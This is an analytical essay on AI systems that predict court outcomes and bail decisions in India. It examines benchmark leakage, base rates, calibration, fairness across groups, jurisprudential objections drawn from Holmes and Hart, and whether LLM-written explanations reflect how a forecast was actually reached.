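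Experts predicted outcomes better than the models in the 2024 study, but students did worse than the models in the 2026 study. This is not good evidence that the models improved, because the later study tested predictions about single claims instead of whole cases and scored those predictions differently. In both studies, the people worked from a few sentences that an LLM had extracted from the judgment. Neither study compared the models with a lawyer who had the whole file.

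Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a judgment may hint at the result. They also removed more than half of the 52,339 cases because the decision was only one page long. Many of those were simple matters in which the claimant withdrew or the employer never replied. Excluding them makes sense in a study of legal reasoning, but an overloaded court has many such cases, and forecasts for them would probably be much more accurate.

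### What Vichara's 81.5 measures

Nair and Anish report that Vichara, using GPT-4o mini, reached a macro F1 of 81.5 on the PredEx test cases. Half of the test appeals succeeded, so a program that always predicted "dismissed" would have a macro F1 of only 33.

Vichara's input is a problem because the system works out the result from the court's own rulings. Its instructions to the LLM describe the last of these rulings as "the most authoritative and conclusive indication of the court's final position". The score therefore measures how often an LLM can work out who won from a judgment without its closing order. GPT-4o mini got this wrong almost one time in five, which may be due to the model's limitations or to unclear judgments.

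Nair and Anish list four limitations. They tested only Indian appeals, the results vary with the wording of the instructions, three advocates judged only a small sample of the explanations, and the many LLM calls may cost too much. They do not mention leakage. This is a serious omission, since their introduction suggests that such systems could help courts prioritise appeals, and a court can only prioritise appeals it hasn't decided. A registrar who read only the abstract could reasonably conclude that Vichara would correctly forecast four out of five undecided appeals.

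One of the smaller figures also looks wrong. In the experiment that removes one stage at a time, the complete system has a macro F1 of 81.25 on the 56 expert-annotated cases, but the main results give 80.30 for the same system and cases and list 81.25 as its precision. Someone probably copied the wrong column. If so, removing the decision points lowered macro F1 by about nine points, not the "nearly 11" that Nair and Anish report.

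Suppose, generously, that a system could forecast new appeals as well as Vichara classifies decided ones, and was right about 80% of the appeals that would succeed and 80% of those that would fail. In the court that dismisses 700 of 1,000 appeals, it would predict success in 380 cases and be right in 240 of them, or 63%. If only one appeal in ten succeeded, it would predict success in 260 cases and be right in 80, or 31%. Its overall accuracy would be 80% in both courts. Equal numbers of wins and losses make training easier, but a test set balanced this way doesn't show how often a forecast of "likely to succeed" would mislead a judge.

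Among the Indian experiments, NyayaRAG came closest to a forecast when it predicted outcomes from the facts alone. Its accuracy was close to chance, and even those facts came from the judgment.

### Forecasts made before the decision

The American study by Lera and colleagues is probably the best broad test of true forecasting so far. Their system received no document filed on or after the day the case ended, and it calculated win rates only from cases that had finished before the new one began. They trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, just as a court would have to predict new cases from past ones.

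A simpler version that used only basic information, such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, was right for 58% of documents, compared with 61% for the full system. Adding the text of the filings, similar earlier cases and the records of the judges and law firms improved accuracy by only three percentage points, and did not improve it at all in the hardest cases.

When Lera and colleagues compared cases of the same final length, the forecasts did not become more certain as the parties filed more documents. Cases that were hard to predict were hard from the first filing. Disputes over personal injury and similar wrongs were the easiest to predict. Business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest, as were cases with a company on either side. This is discouraging for land and commercial recovery cases, two of the types Justice Bagchi suggested.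 But the American categories are much broader than his, and a narrow group of nearly identical claims could be far easier to predict.

The true figure may also be somewhat better than 61%. Some settlements appear in court records only as dismissals, so the researchers had to count them as losses for the plaintiff. The system had no access to private negotiations or unfiled evidence. A court would not have access to these either, so any forecast a judge might use would have the same limit.

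Researchers have reported higher accuracy for the US Supreme Court. In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), Ruger and colleagues compared forecasts from a simple statistical model with those of legal experts, all made before the cases were argued. The model used only six facts about each case, such as the issue and the type of party, and predicted 75% of the results correctly, while the experts averaged 59%.

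Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a much richer model on cases from the Court's 2010 to 2023 terms, drawn from a collection of about 1,000 decisions. The model used the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the hearing transcripts, but no press commentary. It correctly predicted 82% of cases and 74% of individual justices' votes in the 2024 term, which it had not seen. A website that pools people's predictions got 76% of cases and 80% of votes right.

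The 82% is less impressive when compared with the base rate. The Court has historically ruled for the petitioner, the party that asks it to take the case, at least 66% of the time, according to Feldman, who writes a newsletter on court statistics. The Court decides fewer than 60 argued cases in most terms, so the lead over the website is three or four cases. Stiglitz also urges caution about the small sample. He used recent LLMs to extract information from the filings, and if any of them had learned about the 2024 decisions in training, some of that knowledge could have entered the model's input.

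Information from the hearings made a substantial difference to the accuracy of Stiglitz's model, though much more for some justices than for others. Justice Bagchi wants the judge to see the predicted verdict before the lawyers speak, when this information does not yet exist. Indian hearings differ from American ones, and the result of a cheque case may not depend on the judge's questions. But if oral argument changes results in India too, a forecast at the start of the hearing would be least accurate in the cases where the argument matters most.

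General-purpose LLMs are easier to use than a specially trained model. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. The models got some things surprisingly right, but the usual scores overstated their ability. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the justices' ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. This is the base rate problem again, since anyone who knows which justices usually vote together can predict many votes without reading the file. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

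None of these results comes from the Indian courts with the backlog. The US Supreme Court chooses a few dozen difficult cases a year, and its judges have long public records. A district judge in India may have a thousand cheque cases and no published judgments. The accuracy of forecasts for those cases could be much higher or lower than 61%.

### When 80% means 80%

Judges who use forecasts to decide how much time to give each case need to know which forecasts to trust. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If a calibrated system gives each defendant in 100 cheque cases an 80% chance of conviction, about 80 will be convicted. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident, and a judge who gives each of these cases ten minutes will hurry through 40 cases that end in acquittal, rather than the expected 20.

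A perfectly calibrated program can still be useless. In the court that dismisses 70% of its appeals, a program could give every appeal a 70% chance of dismissal. Its forecasts would be calibrated but would not distinguish one appeal from another. A useful system must also give some cases probabilities near 0 or 100%, and be right about them.

Lera and colleagues did find such cases. When their system gave the plaintiff a more than 90% chance of winning, it was right for 97% of documents. When it gave a more than 90% chance of losing, it was right for 95%. Justice Bagchi's proposal needs this level of reliability, but the system gave either outcome a chance above 90% for only one document in twenty. Forecasts in the middle of the range were right about half the time.

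Many of those near-certain cases may not have been seriously contested. Lera and colleagues suggest that the defendant often gave up or never replied, or that the judge threw out a plainly weak claim. Much routine litigation in American state courts consists of companies suing people who have no lawyer. A forecast that the company will win is then accurate partly because nobody argues the other side, so a high probability does not mean that the defendant had no valid defence.

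Stiglitz reports that his model is well calibrated too. He tested this on about 500 votes, but the nine votes in a case are not independent, so the sample provides less evidence than 500 independent votes would. Human forecasts are not a strong alternative. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers are often overconfident about their own cases and that parties who reject a settlement frequently do worse at trial. Nair and Anish report no calibration for Vichara, which outputs only a 1 or 0 without a probability, so a judge could not tell from it whether a case was close.

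Calibration also depends on the base rate. If half of the appeals in the training data succeed but only three in ten do in the court using the system, the system will usually overestimate the chance of success. Engineers can correct this if they know the real rate, but that rate differs between courts and types of case, and it changes over time.

### New law and new judges

Accuracy on past cases also does not guarantee accuracy on future ones, because courts change. Stiglitz notes that the US Supreme Court changes when a new justice arrives, a technical field such as administrative law becomes partisan, or the Court reopens a settled question. The two Supreme Court studies may already include an example. Stiglitz's model predicted 90% of the decisions from the June rush at the end of the 2024–25 term, apparently because the justices divided along familiar lines. A year later, the LLMs that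 Stillwell and Harrington tested predicted more such divisions than occurred.

Accuracy scores depend partly on how researchers choose their test cases. If they set cases aside at random, the system trains on other cases from the same months and picks up how the court was behaving at the time, which no court could know about next year. Stiglitz and Lera and colleagues both tested their systems on later cases, so their scores already reflect some of the accuracy lost as courts change. The mix of outcomes also changed in the American data. The most common result across all the cases was a loss for the plaintiff, at 44%, but in the later test set it was settlement. Part of this difference arises because the researchers counted cases in the full data and documents in the test set.

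Indian land law shows how much a change in the law can affect compensation. Under the 1894 Act, the state added 30% to the market value of the land it took because the owner had no choice about selling. The statute that has governed most land acquisition since 2014 adds 100%, and in rural areas the market value can first be multiplied by up to two. The ILDC collection covers judgments from 1947 to April 2020, so most of its land cases fall under the old Act. A system that learned compensation amounts from them would forecast far too little for a farmer whose land the state took last year.

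Judges change more often than statutes. India's Supreme Court judges retire at 65 and usually hear cases in groups of two or three, so the result may depend on which judges hear the case. States also regularly transfer district judges between posts. Developers can retrain a system as new decisions appear, but a court with a long backlog produces them slowly. If an appeal takes ten years, then for at least ten years after a new statute takes effect, the system can learn only from appeal judgments under the old law.

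## If a prediction matches what courts usually decide, is it a fair decision?

The accuracy of an outcome prediction system measures how often it agrees with a court. If a system predicted that the High Court would give Kamla Devi nothing for her mango trees, the prediction counts as correct whether or not the High Court was right. The 1894 Act requires a court to consider the damage an owner suffers from losing trees on the land. If the file contained a government officer's valuation of the trees that went unnoticed, the refusal was a legal mistake, and predicting it still raised the system's accuracy score.

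Even a legally correct result can be unfair to the person who receives it. Suppose the file contained no valuation, so the law gave Kamla Devi nothing. She could still object if the judge had decided without hearing her, or if the court routinely reminded only owners with lawyers to file a valuation. High agreement with past decisions therefore doesn't show whether those courts applied the law correctly or treated people fairly.

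### Holmes, Hart and the judge's own question

Some lawyers have held that law is prediction. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his readers to look at law as a bad man would who cares nothing for morals but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Such a man has no interest in legal theory, and to him a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does certain things. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023), a survey of AI models for legal text, begins its account of outcome prediction with Holmes's theory.

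Holmes's definition works well for the people he had in mind, lawyers who appear before judges or advise clients on how to keep out of court. If Kamla Devi asks a lawyer whether to appeal, she needs to know what the High Court will probably do, even if the court will probably be wrong.

Treating the law as a prediction of what courts will do works badly for the judge. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart accepted that private people and their advisers often state the law as a prediction, but argued that this account "cannot apply to the courts' own statements of a legal rule". A judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to guess what she will do next. In the book's opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, Hart writes that a judge who punishes an offender "takes the rule as his guide" and the breach as his reason.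 An onlooker may treat the same rule as a sign that punishment is likely, but for the judge that aspect is "irrelevant to his purposes". *On Hart's Ways* (Finnis, 2007) quotes a shorter version, in which a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

Hart compares a court to the scorer in a game, an analogy that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls instructive. The players first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the rule. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts but the ruling is wrong. Hart contrasts this with an invented game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the scorer's choice counts. The players in that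 game could only predict the scorer's rulings, and the scorer could never make a mistake. Judging a system only by its agreement with courts treats law as scorer's discretion.

The two views have different consequences for an advisory prediction. Suppose a system gives the defendant in a cheque case a 92% chance of conviction. On Holmes's view, the defendant's lawyer should take the figure seriously and perhaps settle. On Hart's view, the judge cannot give it as a reason for convicting, because the conviction of other people is no evidence that this defendant owed the debt. The figure might still be useful as a warning. A judge inclined to acquit when nearly all others would convict may have overlooked the presumption in the holder's favour, and can recheck the statute and the evidence. A district judge may also want to know how the High Court would treat the case on appeal, though she is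 bound by the law that court has declared, not by its probable decision.

On Hart's account, a judge can apply the law without reasoning slowly. A driver who stops at a red light without thinking about the rule is still following it, because he would cite the rule to justify stopping if anyone challenged him. By the same test, a judge who starts from a forecast can still be applying the law if she would use the rule to justify the result, and would abandon the result if the rule did not support it. Hart also imagines judges who decide on a hunch and then "merely choose from a catalogue of legal rules" one that seems to fit. A forecast that comes with ready-made reasons would make this easier to do and harder to notice.

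Some philosophers still defend the predictive view. Green (2014) argues in *Prediction Theories of Law and the Internal Point of View* that it is an important challenge to theories like Hart's, because it rejects the idea that officials must accept legal rules as standards. But even a judge who agreed with Green about what law is would still have to decide the case, and a forecast of her own ruling would give her no grounds for deciding it. Holmes himself thought that judges weigh competing social aims, often without noticing, and that "certainty generally is illusion". If he was right, the 92% partly reflects the preferences of earlier judges, which the present judge may have good reason not to share.

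Kapoor and colleagues conclude that courts should not give decision-makers outcome predictions as final recommendations, and prefer tools that look for specific errors. The US Social Security Administration uses simple software to check its benefits decisions. For example, it flags a refusal that does not address one of the applicant's medical claims. An appeal court would almost certainly send such a refusal back. This seems a better use of the technology, because the software compares the decision with something the law requires rather than with what other officials usually do.

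### When past courts were wrong

A model can match court decisions more often than it is correct. Suppose courts decide 1,000 cheque cases and get 100 wrong. A model matches 900 of the 1,000 decisions, and its disagreements are unrelated to the courts' mistakes. It then matches 810 of the 900 correct decisions and departs from 10 of the 100 wrong ones. If each case has only two possible outcomes, the model is right by chance in those 10. It is therefore right in 820 cases, or 82%, although its published accuracy would be 90%.

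If courts decided 1,000 cases and got 100 of them wrong, a model that matched every decision would repeat all 100 mistakes.

The 82% figure assumes that the model's errors are independent of the courts' errors, and in practice they may not be. Depending on what kind of mistakes the courts make, the model's accuracy could range from 80%, if all its disagreements fell on cases the courts had decided correctly, to 100%, if they all fell on the courts' mistakes.

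The best argument for using predictions as a guide to correct decisions is that they average away random slips, such as a tired judge misreading the date on a demand notice. Nothing in the file makes a slip more likely in one case than another, so a model trained on thousands of cases cannot learn to predict slips. The model learns how courts usually treat a late notice and applies that to the case where the judge slipped. If all the courts' mistakes were slips, a model could disagree with the courts 10% of the time and be right whenever it did.

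Suppose judges tend to disbelieve defendants who say a signature is forged but have no lawyer to cross-examine the other side. A model can learn this mistake because it follows a pattern, and a more accurate model will repeat it more reliably. The accuracy score alone would not show whether a system had learned the law or the prejudice.

*Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) starts from an ideal court whose justices each judge the merits independently and without ideology. In such a court, the best practical way to predict one justice's vote is to follow the majority of the other eight. Justices who vote with a consistent bias are easier to predict, because their record in similar cases shows which way they lean. The gap between a justice's actual predictability and the ideal court's is therefore a rough measure of attitudes the justice held before hearing the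 case, and high prediction accuracy may be a sign of bias.

Political scientists have long used bias to help explain what courts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, the leading models of judicial decisions try to measure how much of a decision comes from law and how much from other factors, such as the judge's ideology. A system built only to match outcomes doesn't have to separate the two.

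Nobody can correct a prediction for the courts' own mistakes by looking up their error rate, because no independent list of right answers exists. Appeals expose some mistakes, but only in the cases people appeal.

### The cases that never reach the data

Collections of judgments leave out cases that settle, cases that a party abandons, and appeals that losers cannot afford to bring. These gaps can make a system unfair, even when researchers try to correct its errors.

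Suppose a district court sets compensation too low in 200 land cases, and the owner has a lawyer in 100 of them. Eighty of the owners with lawyers appeal to the High Court and win, but only 10 of those without lawyers do. A careful developer replaces the district court's figure with the High Court's wherever there was an appeal. This corrects 90 errors and leaves 110 in the data, 20 for owners with lawyers and 90 for owners without. The errors were evenly split between the two groups before the correction, but a system trained on the corrected data would predict lower compensation for owners without lawyers.

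This problem is harder in bail cases, where a court has to estimate, among other things, whether the applicant will return for trial. If it releases 750 of 1,000 applicants and 75 disappear, it knows it was wrong about those 75, but it can't know how many of the 250 it refused would have returned. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the labels a system needs to learn from exist only for people a judge released.

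A system that predicts the judge's decision instead of the applicant's conduct avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because every application ends in a decision. But it cannot detect when a refusal was unnecessary.

### Judges are inconsistent too

The outcome of a case before a human judge also depends partly on chance. In 1974 the US Federal Judicial Center published a study in which 50 judges received identical case files and proposed sentences. For one extortion case, the proposals ranged from three to twenty years in prison. A forecast that gave the same answer for identical files would be fairer in at least that respect.

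The best-known evidence that software can improve on judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a model on past arrests to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Because there was no way to observe whether jailed defendants would have appeared, they relied on the fact that cases are assigned to New York judges more or less at random and that some judges release more people than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was on record, and used the model to select which of them to jail until as many were jailed as under a strict judge. They could then compare the model's selections with the strict judges' decisions.

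In these simulations, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. A second model, which predicted the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' conduct, also did better than the judges themselves. Part of the difference between an individual judge and the typical judge was apparently noise, which directly supports the idea that prediction averages out slips.

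Later studies disagree about how general this is. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges in an American bail system did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. But in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a risk score or an LLM would have made bail decisions worse, apparently because judges there knew something useful that was not in the score.

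Evidence that a bail model can outperform judges does not transfer easily to predicted verdicts in Indian cheque cases. Researchers can check later whether a defendant failed to appear, but usually no later event settles whether the signature on a cheque was genuine. So they can usually show that a model is more consistent than the court, but not that it is more accurate. Consistency helps if the court's errors are slips, but if the errors follow a pattern, a consistent model applies the same mistake to everyone.

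Ash and colleagues, in *In-group bias in the Indian judiciary* (2021), studied about five million criminal cases to see whether judges favoured defendants of their own gender or religion, and found essentially no effect. This is reassuring about individual judges, but the method compares judges with one another, so it would not detect a bias they all shared. If judges of every religion treated Muslim defendants more harshly, a system trained on their decisions would still learn to do the same.

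### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

A system can be equally accurate for two groups but much harsher to one. Each group in the table has 1,000 bail applicants, and the example assumes we know who would have returned for trial.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would return for trial | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, wrongly refused bail | 150 (25%) | 50 (8%) |
| Would disappear | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, wrongly released | 50 (13%) | 150 (38%) |
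| Decided correctly | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

People in group A who would have returned to court are three times as likely to be jailed needlessly as those in group B. Errors about group B more often favor the defendant, and the public bears the consequences. Reporting only the 80% figure would hide this difference.

American lawyers and statisticians have argued over this since 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, the risk score for reoffending. Kapoor and colleagues recount that it was right about 65% of the time, no better than people with no background in criminal justice, and that it had twice as many false positives for Black defendants as for white ones. A false positive here is a person whom the software rated high risk and who did not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's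 race. (Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, raised the separate objection that he could not inspect how COMPAS had arrived at his score.)

Both sides could be right. Suppose that, in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend and 40% of those labelled low risk do, so the labels mean the same thing in both groups. If the software labels 500 people high risk in the first group, it wrongly labels 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend (40%). If it labels 250 people high risk in the second group, it wrongly labels 100 of the 550 who do not reoffend (18%). People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be labelled high risk in the first group, although the overall reoffending rates are close, at 50% and 45%.

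When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot both indicate the same risk of reoffending in each group and have the same error rates for each. A court, not an engineer, has to choose which kind of equality matters more. For bail, equal rates of wrongful refusal seem more important, because someone wrongly jailed gains nothing from a score that is equally reliable for every group. The court also has to publish error rates by group before anyone can debate its choice.

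The data themselves can also be unequal. Researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests, so a heavily policed neighbourhood will appear more dangerous than a lightly policed one where people commit the same offences. Reoffending rates also vary by place. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that Kapoor and colleagues describe, was trained on 1.5 million cases from across the United States. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in those data, so the tool greatly overestimated the risk of violence there.

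### Predicting bail in India

Bail prediction could help the prisoners awaiting trial whom Justice Bagchi's proposal leaves out, if it helped judges release prisoners sooner in clear cases. In *IBPS*, a paper on their Indian Bail Prediction System, Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) report that the median bail application in the High Court of Jammu and Kashmir takes 156 days.

The researchers built the system from the judgments of five High Courts. An LLM read each judgment and filled in a form with the charges, the alleged facts, the arguments on each side, and the applicant's age, health and criminal record. They trained Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, on these forms, with and without the text of the relevant statutes. Since the forms came from finished judgments, the test has the usual leakage problem.

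The best version was 79% accurate, with an F1 score of only 0.55. High Courts granted 76.7% of regular bail applications and 72.9% of applications for anticipatory bail, which protects a person who expects to be arrested. These two types make up 99% of the collection, so always predicting that bail would be granted would match the courts in about 75% of cases. Another version, which received the statutes again when making its prediction, had a slightly better F1 of 0.58 but was only 73% accurate. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the many grants may have skewed the system's learning. This matters because refusals, the rarer outcome, keep people in jail.

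The collection also leaves out some of the decisions that most need checking. The researchers started with over 350,000 cases, found the text of about 250,000 and ended with 150,430. The cases they dropped included orders that gave a result without any facts. A judge who refuses bail in one line may have given the case little thought, and a system trained only on fuller orders learns nothing about such refusals. Only 1.3% of the applications in the collection were withdrawn. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that applicants may be confident of getting relief, but orders recording a withdrawal are often very short, so the same filter probably removed many of them.

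Bail decisions in the data show how predicting a result differs from applying a rule. Courts granted bail in fewer than 20% of cases that cited section 18 of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, which protects Dalits and tribal communities from abuse. This is mostly because section 18 bars anticipatory bail, but the Supreme Court allows an exception when the complaint does not, on its face, describe an offence under the Act. A system that learned to predict refusal whenever a case cites section 18 would be right more than four times out of five, but wrong for the applicants whom the exception protects. Hart remarks that a rule that ends with the word "unless" is still a rule. A judge applying section 18 therefore has to check whether the exception applies.

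Other patterns are harder to judge. Courts released 84.1% of applicants aged 65 or over but only 67.7% of those aged 18 to 30. Leniency towards older applicants may be justified, but a system would learn an unjustified preference in the same way. Srivastava and colleagues give no error rates by gender, caste or religion, and list none of the three among their variables. That is a serious gap in a system meant to promote fairness, especially as they point out that many prisoners awaiting trial come from disadvantaged communities.

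Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) expect that courts may one day use models that can read images as well as text, so in *Judging by Appearances?* they tested whether an applicant's face would bias the prediction. No collection of Indian bail cases includes photographs, so they paired the facts of Indian cases with unrelated pictures of prisoners in Illinois, labelled as Black or white and male or female. They paired each case with pictures from all four groups, so any difference in predictions between the groups had to come from the pictures.

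Before any extra training, the four models were between 42% and 58% accurate. The published figures imply that judges had granted bail in about 63% of the test cases, so always predicting release would have been more accurate than any of the models. The worst model, a version of Qwen, was almost as likely to refuse bail to an applicant whom the judge had released as to one whom the judge had refused, so its refusals gave almost no information about the judge's decision. When the researchers asked the models how confident they were, the models reported high confidence in about 68% of the wrongful refusals.

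Showing the models three similar past cases helped, and training them on bail decisions helped more. The best combination reached 76%. Even then, in about three in ten of the cases where it predicted a refusal, the judge had granted bail. Basu and colleagues conclude that such models are not suitable for courts as they stand, but think improved versions could assist judges.

The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the four groups, although the models refused men slightly more often than women. This result is limited because American racial categories do not match the divisions that matter most in Indian courts, and the case texts had placeholders instead of people's names. A name often reveals religion and sometimes caste, so removing names took away the most likely source of bias. The researchers also hid the pictures from the models during training. This was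 a sensible way to stop them learning from faces, but it means the study does not show what they would learn from a real file with a photograph.

Studies that did include signs of identity have found problems. In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (2023), Girhepuje and colleagues trained a simple decision tree model to predict bail from Hindi court documents. They measured a gap of 0.237 between predictions for inputs associated with Hindus and those associated with Muslims, on a scale where 0 means that both groups receive favourable predictions equally often. *InSaAF* (2024), by Tripathi and colleagues, tested whether two early Meta LLMs could tell if a given Indian law applied to a situation, and varied the social identity of the person involved. Extra training on legal material improved the models' combined score for accuracy and equal treatment. Both studies used models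 that are now far out of date, and neither shows how the strongest current LLMs would treat an Indian bail application.

A court could test with fairly little work whether the forecast depends on an applicant's apparent religion. It could take several hundred bail files, change only the applicant's name, for example from Ramesh Sharma to Rashid Khan, and count how often the forecast changed. Repeating the test with men's and women's names would take almost no extra work. But if the police had described Hindu and Muslim applicants differently, changing the name would leave that difference in the file.

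## Do the written explanations show why the outcome was predicted?

Many outcome prediction systems write an explanation for each forecast, but it may not show what the forecast depended on. An LLM can write a page of sound legal argument about the seriousness of a charge and the risk that the applicant will flee, whether or not either affected its answer. If Rashid Khan's religion counted against him, a judge reading the explanation may not see that the forecast should be disregarded. Courts therefore still need to test bail files by changing the applicant's name.

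### What a judge's reasons are for

When the High Court refuses Kamla Devi compensation for her mango trees, it explains that she produced no evidence of their value. She learns from this that the law compensates owners for trees, and her neighbours along the bypass learn to have theirs valued before the hearing. If the file did contain a government officer's valuation, her lawyer can point to the page, and the Supreme Court can correct the mistake without rehearing the whole case.

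Writing reasons also constrains the judge. A judge inclined to refuse the claim has to look for a ground, and may come across the valuation while looking. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning they could not find an honest argument for the result they had in mind.

Written reasons lose much of this value if they are not the court's real reasons. If the court refused because it rarely pays owners without a lawyer, an appeal about evidence would not address the problem, and a neighbour who paid for a valuation would have wasted her money.

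Researchers make a similar distinction for software. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A judge can assess plausibility by reading the explanation, but nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers assess faithfulness with indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats assessing faithfulness as an unsolved problem, because the tests' conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

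### Highlighted passages

The simplest explanations highlight the passages that mattered most to the forecast, and researchers can test these highlights by experiment. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the court found a violation when it reads the facts of a case, but 50% when it reads a blank page, a difference of 40 points. With only the highlighted passages, the model gives 85%, which recovers 35 of the 40 points, a sufficiency of 0.88. With only the highlighted passages deleted, it gives 60%, which lowers the forecast by 30 of the 40 points, a comprehensiveness of 0.75. High scores on both measures suggest that the highlights mark what the model used.

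In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) applied these measures to a classifier for European Court of Human Rights cases. Two automatic methods picked out passages. For ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, a legal expert also marked the facts that supported this result, and a second expert judged all three sets of passages. The automatic highlights had strong faithfulness scores, but the models' reasons for predicting a violation differed substantially from the experts'.

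Ten cases are too few to show how often this happens. But the result is useful, because when a highlight accurately shows that the model relied on a legally irrelevant passage, the judge can see that the forecast has a bad basis. If a developer adjusted the highlights until lawyers liked them, the judge would lose that warning and the forecast would stay the same.

Good highlights do not show that a system is fair either. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, retrained a legal language model with a penalty meant to make it rely less on stereotypes. The gaps between demographic groups did not shrink and accuracy did not change, but the highlights became worse at reproducing the model's prediction in all five training runs. A scrambled version of the penalty had the same effect. El Kacemi and colleagues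 conclude that auditors must measure a legal AI system's fairness directly, because the quality of its explanations can change while its fairness stays the same.

### Explanations in prose

LLMs write their explanations as ordinary text, either freely or in a fixed form. The usual form, which law students learn, is issue, rule, application and conclusion. For Kamla Devi's trees, the issue is whether the state must pay for them, the rule is section 23 of the 1894 Act, the application is that the owner filed no evidence of value, and the conclusion is a refusal. The five headings in Vichara's explanations adapt this pattern. A fixed form makes gaps easier to spot, since an empty "rule" section is obvious, but it also makes weak reasoning look like a judgment.

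The easiest way to score a written explanation is to count the words and phrases it shares with one written by an expert. This is a poor measure for law, where "The appeal is allowed" and "The appeal is not allowed" share four words out of five but report opposite outcomes. Nair and Anish scored Vichara's explanations this way for four models, using the expert texts in PredEx and ILDC, and Qwen2.5-7B came first on most of the measures. When advocates rated the same models, Qwen came last for connecting the facts to the outcome.

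Comparing the content of explanations is more useful, as Malik and colleagues did when they released ILDC in 2021. They gave legal experts judgments without the final decision, and the experts identified the outcome in 94% of cases, against 78% for the best model. To find which parts of each judgment the model relied on, the researchers hid parts of the text and measured how much its prediction changed. These parts differed significantly from those the experts chose. That model is now very old, but the comparison shows that a system can be right in most cases for reasons that lawyers would not give.

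### What three advocates thought of Vichara

Nair and Anish asked three practising advocates, each with seven or eight years' experience, to rate 25 explanations from each of the four LLMs used in Vichara. The advocates received the judgment and the predicted outcome with each explanation. They rated clarity, linking (how well the explanation connects the facts to the predicted outcome) and usefulness from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The table shows the average ratings and each model's accuracy on PredEx.

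| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 81.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 71.7% |

The advocates agreed fairly well, with a kappa (1 is complete agreement) of 0.66 for clarity, 0.70 for linking and 0.63 for usefulness. This suggests that they applied a common standard and would probably agree about other explanations of the same kind.

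The standard had little to do with whether the prediction was right. Mistral was the least accurate of the four models but wrote the second-best explanations. GPT-4o mini averaged 4.96 for linking over 75 ratings, so the advocates took off only three marks in total. Nair and Anish do not report how many of the 25 predictions were wrong, but at the model's usual accuracy it would be four or five. If so, most of the ratings for explanations of wrong predictions were perfect. The guidelines told the advocates to give a 5 when the justification "clearly supports the predicted decision", and did not require them to consider whether that decision was correct.

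Nair and Anish define usefulness in the main text as help in understanding the court's reasoning, but the guidelines for the advocates define it as help in understanding the AI's. Vichara's explanations help only with the court's reasoning. The system predicts the outcome in its fifth stage and writes the explanation in the sixth, when the LLM receives the predicted outcome along with the court's ruling and the reasons the court gave. The LLM's instructions are to show "why the court ruled the way it did". A faithful explanation of the prediction would be much shorter, stating only that the court's ruling gave the appellant at least part of what she wanted.

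The explanations may still be good summaries of judgments and useful to law students. But for an undecided appeal, the LLM would have to produce the reasoning itself, and the advocates' marks do not measure how well it would do that.

To test how much the explanations depend on the outcome, researchers could give the sixth stage the wrong outcome for half of the cases, hide the court's ruling, and ask advocates to rate the explanations without knowing which had the wrong outcome. If both halves got similar marks, high marks would be no reason to trust a forecast. Nair and Anish do not report trying this. They did ask the advocates to rate explanations from versions of Vichara with one stage missing, and every version got lower marks than the complete system. However, they say this test used 15 explanations, but the complete system's marks are identical to those from the earlier 25, so they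 may have compared different cases.

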